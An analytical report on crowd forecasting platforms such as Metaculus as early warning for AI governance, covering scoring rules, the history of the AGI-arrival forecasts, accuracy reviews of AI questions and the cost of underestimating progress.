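# Crowd forecasting platforms such as Metaculus as early warning for AI governance

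## What Metaculus is and how its forecasts could warn governments

Metaculus is a crowd forecasting website. It collects many people's estimates of how likely future events are, combines them into one number and scores the forecasters once the outcome is known. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched it in 2015. Since 2022 it has been a public-benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to public goals. Its questions cover science, health, geopolitics and many other subjects. One of the most cited is when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.

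Governments might care about such a forecast because laws take years to write. If a public forecast changed well before a dangerous technology arrived, officials could use that time to prepare. The forecast's reliability depends on how Metaculus produces it.

### From question to score

Anyone with an account can propose a question, and Metaculus staff write many themselves. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit them. In its general FAQ, Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, since readers could disagree about whether it had happened. The suggested improvement is to forecast the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050, which anybody will be able to look up. But the score is only a stand-in for collapse, so officials could learn little about the risk of collapse even from an excellent forecast of the score.

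Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how and when it is settled. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, in that two careful readers should agree on what counts. Such criteria are harder to write for questions about the more distant future, because the author has to anticipate the different ways events could turn out.

Forecasters then use a slider to set a probability for a yes-or-no question or, for a date question, draw a curve that spreads their probability over the possible dates. They can revise their forecasts until the question closes. Metaculus hides the combined forecast for a while after a question opens so that the first few guesses do not anchor everyone else.

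Metaculus combines individual forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In an example from its FAQ, Alex says 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. If Cedar then joins with 20%, the median drops to 60%, and it would drop no further if Cedar said 1%. This resistance to outliers protects the forecast from people who are badly misinformed or not serious, but it also means that one well-informed person with alarming news can hardly move the number until others change their forecasts too.

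Only the site's administrators can resolve a question. Besides "yes" or "no", they can resolve it as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, or annul it when the facts are clear but the wording fails to cover them. Ambiguous and annulled questions don't count towards anyone's score. For the questions it considers most consequential, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to decide the outcome.

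Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Metaculus scores its own forecasters differently, using the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, according to its *Scores FAQ*. The Baseline score compares a forecaster with chance. On a yes-or-no question it equals 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, so a 50% forecast scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. The Peer score compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. The table shows what various forecasts would score on an event with a true chance of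 80%.

| Forecast | Brier if it happens | Brier if not | Average Brier | Baseline if it happens | Baseline if not | Average Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 | +48 | −74 | +24 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | +68 | −132 | +28 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 | +85 | −232 | +21 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.20 | +99 | −564 | −34 |

Under both rules, forecasters who believe an event is 80% likely get the best score on average by reporting 80% rather than exaggerating. But the rules differ in how they penalize forecasters who miss rare disasters. If a catastrophe happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.98 and 0.998, while their Baseline scores are −564 and −897. Brier scores alone can therefore hide serious mistakes about unlikely events, and many of the events that governments most want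 warning of look unlikely beforehand.

Metaculus also averages each score over the period the question is scheduled to be open, so a forecaster who reaches the right answer early generally scores higher than one who reaches it at the end. This is a sensible incentive for a warning system.

A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus' public case for its method, claims that the community prediction is well calibrated and points to its published track record. Calibration alone doesn't show much skill, since a person who says 50% for every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated. A calibrated forecaster who always says 70% averages a Brier score of 0.21, while one who always says 90% averages 0.09, where lower is better. The second forecaster scores better because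 they are better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and a warning needs this skill as well as calibration.

Metaculus forecasters submit probabilities directly and stake no money, competing instead for leaderboard places, medals and some cash prizes. On a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, traders buy and sell shares that pay out if an event occurs, and the price serves as the probability. The Metaculus approach suits questions about the distant future, since nobody has to tie up money until 2040 to make a forecast about 2040. But a well-informed trader can shift a market's price by betting a large sum, whereas a Metaculus forecaster contributes only one forecast to a median.

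### Why Aguirre wanted forecasts

Aguirre co-founded Metaculus at about the same time as the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he set up with the physicist Max Tegmark and others to steer powerful technologies away from disaster. He now runs the institute. In February 2025 he told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the timing was deliberate. He said that anyone who wanted to steer the future had to know something about what might happen, and also, "conditionally, if we did X and Y, what might that do?" He also wanted to find out who was good at predicting.

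Aguirre (2016), in *Predicting the Future (of Life)*, imagined a worried scientist asking an expert for the probability that runaway warming turns Earth into Venus. The expert answers three times that it isn't very likely, which could mean one in a million or one in ten. Without a number, nobody can decide how much to spend on the danger or rank it against nuclear war or an engineered virus. Jacqueline Ronson, in *The Crowd Sees Tomorrow Coming*, a profile for the magazine *Inverse*, reported that Aguirre blamed public complacency about AI on a shortage of credible predictions.

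Aguirre's remedy was to break a large danger into small questions. For a nuclear war that began in the Baltic, he would ask whether ethnic Russians in Estonia would stage significant protests within five years, whether NATO would then send more troops, whether ten or more demonstrators would die, and whether the violence would grow into a military conflict. Each question is easier to judge than the chance of nuclear war as a whole, and together they give a probability for one route to it. Enough such routes would make what Aguirre called a probability map, which would have many errors and gaps but would still be better than nothing.

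### Three uses of a forecast in governance

The simplest use is timing. If a forecast puts AGI five years away, a government knows roughly how long it has to write rules, train inspectors or negotiate a treaty. Aguirre made a similar point about people in AI safety, though not about legislators, when he told Filan that an AGI forecast of 2030 rather than 2035 makes "quite a big difference" to what they think about. Metaculus states its aim more generally, as helping the public and policymakers anticipate the future.

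A second use is to compare policies through conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. Metaculus has a format for this, the conditional pair. Imagine that forecasters give a 3% chance of a major AI-assisted attack by 2032 if a country passes a licensing law, and 5% if it doesn't. The gap isn't necessarily the benefit of the law, because a frightening near miss would make both the law and a later attack more likely. The law may therefore be more likely to pass when the danger is already higher, and the forecast that assumes it passes could come out higher even though the law helps. Scoring can't fully correct this, because Metaculus annuls whichever half of the pair rests on an assumption that turned out false, so if the law passes, nobody learns whether the 5% was right.

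Aguirre's remark about "X and Y" shows that he had conditional questions in mind from the start, and they are still hard to forecast. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but he puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

The most ambitious proposed use is a forecast trigger, a rule fixed in advance that requires a specific action when a forecast crosses a chosen probability. For example, Parliament might legislate that licensing begins once the community prediction puts the chance of AGI within three years at 50%.

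Aguirre's own programme relies on triggers of another sort. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should prevent the building of AGI and superintelligence until developers can show that such systems are safe and controllable. He proposes four measures:

- Developers would report the computation behind any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or run at more than 10¹⁸ a second.
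- Governments would cap training at 10²⁷ operations and running speed at 10²⁰ a second.
- Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, which means that they would pay for harm without anyone having to prove fault.
- Regulators would license systems in tiers. A system strong in none of those three properties would need nothing, one strong in all three would need approval before training, and anything above the caps would be forbidden.

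Computation and capability trigger all of these rules, and forecasts have only a supporting role in the essay. Aguirre cites the Metaculus AGI questions as evidence that little time remains, reporting a 25% chance of AGI by some definition within one to two years and 50% within two to five. He attributes the figures to expert predictors with proven track records, a generous description given that anyone may join the site. In his notes, he also lists prediction aggregators among the tools that could help a society agree on facts.

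It makes sense to tie law to computation because, as Aguirre told Spencer Greenberg (2025) in *AI*, an episode of the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, regulators can measure and audit it, and countries can make agreements about it without arguing over what words mean. A median of volunteers' opinions is a less firm basis for law, and companies would have a motive to manipulate it if money depended on it. But a forecast can change years before anyone starts the training run, and it can reflect progress that a count of operations misses, such as better algorithms. Aguirre concedes that better algorithms may force the caps lower or make them irrelevant.

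### What Metaculus did for its founder

When Filan asked how useful Metaculus had been to the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre answered, "Surprisingly little, I have found, actually." He said that once a question is well defined, it hardly ever matters whether the answer is 70% or 80%. He thought the value lay in first deciding what one needs to know for a decision and turning that into questions with definite answers, almost regardless of how the questions turned out.

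Simple arithmetic supports his point about 70% and 80%. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss. It is worth buying whenever the loss is more than 5% likely, so 70% and 80% lead to the same decision. A rise from 1% to 10% changes the decision, and Aguirre told Filan that people underrate differences of that size.

He also offered counterexamples. He recalled that before the war in Ukraine, Metaculus gave a much higher probability of war than most people did, and he believed that some people left the country because of the forecast. He added that few people take Metaculus so seriously. His other example was AGI, where he thought that the difference between a date of 2030 and 2035, or a probability of 30% and 70%, affected what people worked on.

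Aguirre's verdict carries some weight because he had every reason to speak well of his own creation. Yet the institute is an odd test case because it already wants mandatory licensing for the most advanced systems and a pause in AGI development, so it has less use for probabilities than a ministry that is still choosing a policy. A few months later, he gave Greenberg a more general explanation. Prediction does "a surprisingly small part of the job" of deciding, he said, because people also need a structure that connects forecasts to their goals, and they often need many detailed forecasts quickly. He expected AI forecasters to supply the speed, but he and Metaculus were still thinking about the structure.

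### Lead time, accuracy and action

The Ukraine story contains what a government would need from a warning, and each part can fail separately.

Lead time, the interval between a warning and the event, has to be compared with how long the responder needs to act. By Aguirre's count, the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. A forecast that changes one year before an event might therefore support an emergency order, but it would come too late for a similar law.

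Measuring accuracy means counting both missed events and false alarms, and one success over Ukraine cannot show how often Metaculus forecasts produce false alarms. A 30% forecast isn't wrong just because the event didn't happen. It is a false alarm only if someone has chosen 30% as the threshold for acting. A lower threshold would catch more real dangers but also trigger more needless responses, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

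An early, correct forecast can still change nothing if no official sees it or if no one with authority has decided beforehand how to respond.

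## The Metaculus questions on when general AI will arrive

Metaculus has two questions on when AGI will arrive, both open since 2020. The criteria for AGI are fairly easy to meet in one and much harder in the other, so the median forecasts can be years apart even when forecasters agree about how fast AI is improving.

### What would count as general AI

The weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 18 January of that year. Metaculus lists its author only as "Anthony", who is presumably Aguirre. Under the early wording, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, a single AI system has to do four things:

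- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the type that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that has since ended
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to interpret
- reach the 75th percentile of human students in the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
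- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The same system must be able to explain an exam answer or describe its progress in the game, so developers can't just combine four specialist programs. The early wording also required the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. That limit would be hard to meet for a model trained on much of the internet, and the question no longer included it by 2026.

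A public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers can settle the question. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. The answer is the date on which someone first described the system publicly, even if the judges accept it only later. Officials could therefore learn that weak AGI had arrived some months earlier.

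The stronger question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 23 August. It requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges trying to expose the machine can send it images and audio as well as text. The system must also control a robot to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. On a broad collection of exam questions, it must score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average. It must also solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark on the first attempt.

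### The medians since 2020

According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the weaker question began with about 20 forecasters and a median of 2050. The median fluctuated because there were so few forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), Alexander recalled that it had reached 2033 during 2020 and then drifted up to the 2040s. The table shows the medians for both questions from then on, with the time remaining in brackets. The December 2022 figure comes from *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), on the blog New Savanna.

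| Date of forecast | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | October 2042 (about 20 years) | Mid-2057 (about 35 years) |
| April 2022 | 2033 (about 11 years) | – |
| December 2022 | 30 October 2027 (4.9 years) | – |
| 2023 | January 2026 (about 3 years) | October 2031 (about 8 years) |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 (2.0 years) | – |
| February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 (5.1 years) |
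| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (1.8 years) | – |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 (2.0 years) | June 2033 (7.6 years) |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (2.0 years) | February 2033 (6.6 years) |
| July–October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (about 1 year) | 8 November 2030 (just over 4 years) |

In roughly a year, the median forecast for the weaker question moved almost 17 years earlier, and the one for the stronger question about 26 years. Neither question had resolved by the date of the last row.

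### Whether the medians moved before the advances

The first big drop came in April 2022. Alexander reported that the median on the weaker question fell to 2033 in a single week, just after the announcements of the image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind paper arguing that developers had been training their models inefficiently. The drop cut the remaining time from about 20 years to about 10, which he found odd because he could think of four or five equally exciting results in the previous decade. A good forecast already allows for expected progress, so a drop this large means that the crowd either had badly underestimated AI or was now overreacting.

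Alexander also worried about an information cascade, in which people copy one another's confidence without adding evidence. Many of the site's AI forecasters read LessWrong, a forum where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had just announced that he expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon. The number of forecasters on the question also rose from 284 to 354 in about a month, and if the newcomers expected AGI sooner, they could have shifted the median without anyone changing their mind.

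Some forecasters had better reasons. One had doubted that anybody would bother to combine language and game playing in one system. When DeepMind presented such a system, Gato, in May 2022, this forecaster moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026. That was a careful response to the resolution criteria, but it still came after the announcement.

The medians look better when compared with when the public began paying attention. The median for the weaker question had fallen to 2028 by the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A minister who had followed the question since April would have had about seven months' notice that something was changing before most voters heard of it.

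In the comments on Chris_Leong's LessWrong post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), one commenter fitted a straight line to the history of the median forecast for the stronger form of AGI. The median was falling by 5.5 years per year, and on that trend the forecast date would match the current date on 9 October 2025. Using only the data from 2022 onwards, the same method gave 31 October 2023. Another commenter pointed out that a single steep drop in early 2022, followed by little movement, fitted the data about as well. Both dates passed and the question stayed open.

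Between February and October 2025, the median forecast on the stronger question moved in the wrong direction, to a date more than three years later. Many experts shifted the same way. Longterm Wiki's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, which summarizes an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains that expected timelines shortened after OpenAI released its reasoning models o1 and o3, then lengthened as the models' limits became clear. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, later described another reversal. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", but two months later he called them "alien tools" that were shaking up his profession.

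Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the next 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress. During part of that period, the median forecast on the stronger Metaculus question moved later. It was slow to move earlier again. Longterm Wiki recorded it at September 2032 in March 2026, and it was at February 2033 in June.

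Both medians then moved earlier, by almost ten months for the weaker question and more than two years for the stronger one. Metaculus showed the new dates sometime between July and October 2026, probably before 23 September, because that was the lower quartile for the weaker question. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced a run of striking results that September, but the timing of the shift is too uncertain to tell whether forecasters anticipated them.

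### Why a date can recede while AI improves

The median forecast date on the weaker question was about two years away in December 2024, October 2025 and June 2026. A perfectly consistent forecaster can produce this pattern, even though it looks as if the crowd keeps being wrong.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that the system has a 30% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *t* years is 0.7 to the power of *t*, which falls to one half after 1.9 years. If a year passes and the system doesn't arrive, the forecaster's median wait is still 1.9 years, so the median date moves a year later even though the forecaster is no more pessimistic about AI progress.

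In December 2024, Metaculus gave a 25% chance that weak AGI would arrive by 10 September 2025, 50% by 11 December 2026 and 75% by 5 October 2029. Once the first date had passed without weak AGI, a forecaster who had learned nothing else would discard the first 25% and move the median to the old 62.5% point. That point falls in May 2028 on a straight line between the two later dates, and around the start of 2028 on a more realistic curve. The median in October 2025 was 17 October 2027, earlier than both estimates. By this rough check, the median's move to a later date doesn't show that forecasters had come to expect slower AI progress, and they may have come to expect slightly faster progress.

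Elapsed time explains less of the 2025 shift in the stronger question's forecast. In February, forecasters collectively gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive by October 2026, and that date was still a year away when the median reached June 2033. Even if the passing months had ruled out half of that 25%, the median should have moved later by two years at most. It moved by more than three, so forecasters had also become more cautious.

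A question can also stay open because of one criterion. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of the weaker question's four tests as passed in February 2026. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. His count is a little generous because it combines three models and the question requires a single one, but later models are better at all three tasks.

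*Montezuma's Revenge* is a difficult test for AI. The player has to fetch keys and avoid traps for a long time before scoring anything, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little feedback. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human benchmark on 57 Atari games, including this one, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play and couldn't discuss what it was doing. The essay *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that Agent57 and GPT-3 together had met the spirit of the question by 2020, and that it stayed open only because it required a single system that could learn this game.

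Forecasts about the game have also moved later. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) is about when AI will learn the game in under 30 minutes. In August 2025 the median forecast was 28 February 2026, and by November it was 29 April 2026.

### What AI could do by late 2026

By then AI agents were finishing much longer and more varied games. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps. In September GPT-6 Astra completed the puzzle game *Portal* on its own in 24 hours, at a cost of $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The same model won *NetHack*, an unforgiving dungeon game, on its third attempt. Kenny (2026) reported in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that the model wrote its own software for playing, though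 it worked through a text terminal and could consult the game's source code. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model also scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out.

None of this formally satisfies the Atari criterion, which specifies a particular game, visual input and a limit on practice. But it makes it likely that AI systems could meet the criterion, so when the question resolves may depend largely on when someone runs the test or a developer says that its model would pass.

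Because of this gap, a government that used the median as a warning and took 3 September 2027 as the likely arrival of broadly capable AI would have been planning for something that was largely there already. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, as Todd notes. OpenAI was also declaring that the AGI era had begun, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* examined that claim. The criteria can also mislead in the other direction, because a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

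The stronger question has a similar problem because it requires a robot to assemble a model car. If robots were still too clumsy to do that, the question would stay open even if software could do nearly all office work or help to attack a power grid. Lawmakers would want to know about such software long before a robot could assemble the car.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add that no AGI forecasts have yet resolved, so the field cannot use them to check calibration. They still see value in the forecasts' general direction, because expert surveys and models based on computing power have also moved towards earlier dates. These methods share some evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than if they were fully independent, but it makes it less likely that the shift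 is a quirk of the Metaculus crowd.

### The wider set of AI questions

Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The latest forecast was 28.1 months. Adding that to the weaker question's median gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the stronger question. A superintelligence should be able to pass the stronger tests, so it shouldn't arrive first. Medians from different groups of people don't have to add up exactly, but a commenter on Chris_Leong's post noticed the same inconsistency in 2023, when the gap was several years.

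A series called "Five years after AGI" comes closer to what a government would need to plan for. Its forecasters expect 39.7% of the US population to be in work by then, compared with roughly 60% now, and economic growth of 7.41% a year worldwide. They put the chance of human extinction at 1%. The extinction question had 168 forecasters, but many of the others had very few:

| Five years after AGI | Median forecast | Forecasters |
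|---|---|---|
| US employment-to-population ratio | 39.7% | 28 |
| World economic growth per year | 7.41% | 35 |
| People in extreme poverty | 6.47% | 35 |
| Deaths from infectious disease per 100,000 people | 70.7 | 14 |
| AI companies bound to share windfall profits | 1% chance | 41 |

With only 14 forecasters, a few more could change the combined forecast considerably. The forecasters also disagree widely. For employment, the middle half of the combined forecast runs from 17.7% to 55.6%, which could mean anything from a severe recession to the end of work for most adults. If AGI arrives at the stronger question's median date, nobody will be able to score these forecasts until late 2035.

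Metaculus also has a separate Labor Hub. One of its nearer-term employment questions is whether jobs in American finance and professional services will fall by more than 1% in any single month before 2030. In June 2026, the combined forecast from 11 people was a 6% chance. A question like this suits a labour ministry better than one about when AGI will arrive, because official statistics can settle it and the ministry already has policies for unemployment.

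The AGI forecasts have influenced people who work on AI safety, as Aguirre told Filan, but there is little sign that governments noticed when the median dates moved much earlier in 2022 and 2023. Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would have no fire alarm, meaning no signal so public that everyone would feel free to react. Chris_Leong wondered in a post whether the shift in the medians was such an alarm after all. Ben Pace replied in a comment that it obviously wasn't, because "most governments don't know that metaculus exists".

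## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Neither AGI question has resolved, so nobody can score those forecasts yet. More than a hundred narrower AI questions on Metaculus have resolved, and between 2021 and 2023 several people checked how accurate the crowd had been on them. These studies cover forecasts made when AI was much weaker than it is now.

### Settled questions on Metaculus, 2021 to 2023

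The earliest review, from July 2021, covered 64 resolved questions. It used the community prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. On 41 yes-or-no questions about whether something would happen by a deadline, the crowd expected about 17 developments, and 11 happened. If the forecasts had been right and the events independent, the chance of a total that low would have been 2.5%, which suggests that the crowd expected AI to move faster than it did. But the events are not independent, since one breakthrough or slowdown can settle several questions at once. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-maker that later studied the same issue, summarized the evidence as weak and inconclusive.

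The review also included 16 numeric questions. Half came out faster than forecast and half slower. Only two answers fell within the middle half of the crowd's range, where about eight should have, so the crowd was far too confident on these questions.

In 2023 a critic described the crowd's performance on yes-or-no AI questions as near chance, because its Brier score of 0.237 was close to the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Metaculus replied that the critic had scored only some of the questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the community prediction scored 0.207. (The 2021 review reached the same total of 64 by including numeric and date questions.)

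A score of 0.207 is only slightly better than guessing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives better historical scores, from 0.107 to 0.126, for Metaculus questions on all subjects, which may be because AI questions are harder.

Metaculus also tested whether a good crowd could score this badly through bad luck. Its researchers assumed that each of the 64 events had exactly the probability the crowd had given it, drew random outcomes many times and scored the crowd against each set. This perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The simulation is good evidence against the claim that the crowd was guessing, but it can't show that the real crowd was well calibrated, because a somewhat miscalibrated crowd could easily get the same score on so few questions.

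The crowd did better on 88 numeric and date questions. Metaculus scored these by averaging the Brier score, where lower is better, over every possible cutoff. The community prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the whole range.

Open Philanthropy's study is more useful for finding out what kind of progress forecasters misjudge. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus for a tournament with prize money, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The study scored Metaculus' weighted forecast, which gives more influence to people with better records, as it stood when each question closed. The average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on the site. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly across a question's range scores 0. Many of the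 tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for Metaculus and probably explains some of the gap.

The forecasts showed no overall bias across the 69 questions. But forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, so errors on those questions have little relevance to AI. The benchmark errors are more relevant, and forecasters on other panels have since also underestimated benchmark progress.

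### Other panels since 2024

The forecasts in this part did not come from the Metaculus crowd. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of that year. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

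| Subject | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | 60% chance | Yes |
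| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level to high | 30% chance | Yes |

The forecasters did well on mathematics and were a little too optimistic about software. Their largest benchmark error was on hacking, and their largest error on the three risk levels was on weapons of mass destruction. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Some thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. The three risk forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters by, but governments would particularly want to be warned about hacking and weapons of mass destruction.

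Todd found larger errors among members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs with more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. In August 2025 Todd, who is a member, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. Most panellists also expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it was doing so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

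The forecasters did not underestimate AI in every area. Most expected it to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has had little. He also checked a handful of his own forecasts, not a random sample of questions. Benchmark scores and revenue both depend partly on how fast models improve, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake about the pace of AI rather than several separate ones.

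### The Millennium Prize miss

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved one by the time AI companies became interested. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year.

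On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, along with a computer-checked version. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported that AI-assisted work had solved several of the Millennium Prize problems by December.

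A 5% event should happen one time in twenty, so this result alone doesn't prove that the forecast was unreasonable. The forecasters also lacked important information. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), its researchers heard rumours on 1 September that others had solved two of the problems. They set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones, and it had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Outsiders could not have tested that model in July, and even OpenAI had not yet decided to try the problems. Public forecasters will have the same difficulty with any dangerous ability that first appears inside a company.

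Metaculus had several similar questions, though apparently none with a 2026 deadline. The closest was isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), which stood at 38% in November 2025 with 230 forecasters. It had no early deadline, so the 38% can't be compared directly with the 5%. Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* had a deadline of July 2025. Its forecast was 0.8%, and no AI system had solved one by then.

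Metaculus forecasters gave a 58% chance on *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which allowed a solution by anyone. On a related date question, 61 forecasters gave only a 25% chance of a solution before October 2028. An official who saw only one of these pages would have formed a very different impression from someone who saw only the other.

Forecasts also depend on what counts as solved. LEAP's version of the question requires the Clay Institute to accept the solution, which in turn requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he therefore gave only 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median.

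Under those rules, a proof from September 2026 can't count before September 2028. Mayland's 2% forecast should get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before his deadline. He read the question correctly, but a minister who took the 2% as the chance of AI reaching that level of mathematics would have been badly misled.

### The cost of expecting slow progress

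When AI advances faster than forecast, governments have less time to prepare than they expected. Todd predicted that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it came close to that more than three years early. A government that had relied on his date to schedule a law that took as long as the EU's AI Act could have lost nearly all the time it needed.

Expecting AI advances too soon also causes problems. Companies may have to comply with rules for systems that don't exist yet, and officials may ignore the next warning. Still, a premature rule is easier to correct than a late one, because a government can usually postpone or repeal it but can't go back and prepare for a disaster that has already happened.

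A government could correct for a crowd's bias by acting at a lower probability, but only if the bias stayed the same, and it hasn't. If a crowd tends to put the probability of dangerous advances at half what it should be, a government that wants to act at 50% could act when the forecast reaches 25%. But the 2021 review suggested that forecasters expected too much progress, so a correction based on it would have made the forecasts of 2025 and 2026 underestimate progress even more.

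### Testing forecasts of rare disasters

Suppose that forecasters give a 1% chance to each of 100 independent disasters and none of them happens. If the true chance of each was 3%, the probability that none would happen is still 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A hundred events are therefore only just enough to rule out a risk three times as high as the forecast. With 64 events, that probability is about 14%, so the higher risk remains quite plausible. For disasters with a forecast of 0.1%, the same test would take about 1,000 events. AI disasters would also share causes, so in practice the test would take more events than this.

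It is also hard to tell from scores whether a forecaster has understated a small risk. If the true probability is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². When the true probability is 3%, a forecaster who says 3% has an expected score of 0.0291. One who says 1% understates the risk threefold, but their expected score is 0.0295, only 0.0004 worse. The Baseline score that Metaculus uses penalizes the error more heavily, but the expected loss is still only about 2 points out of 81. Luck would easily hide either difference on a leaderboard.

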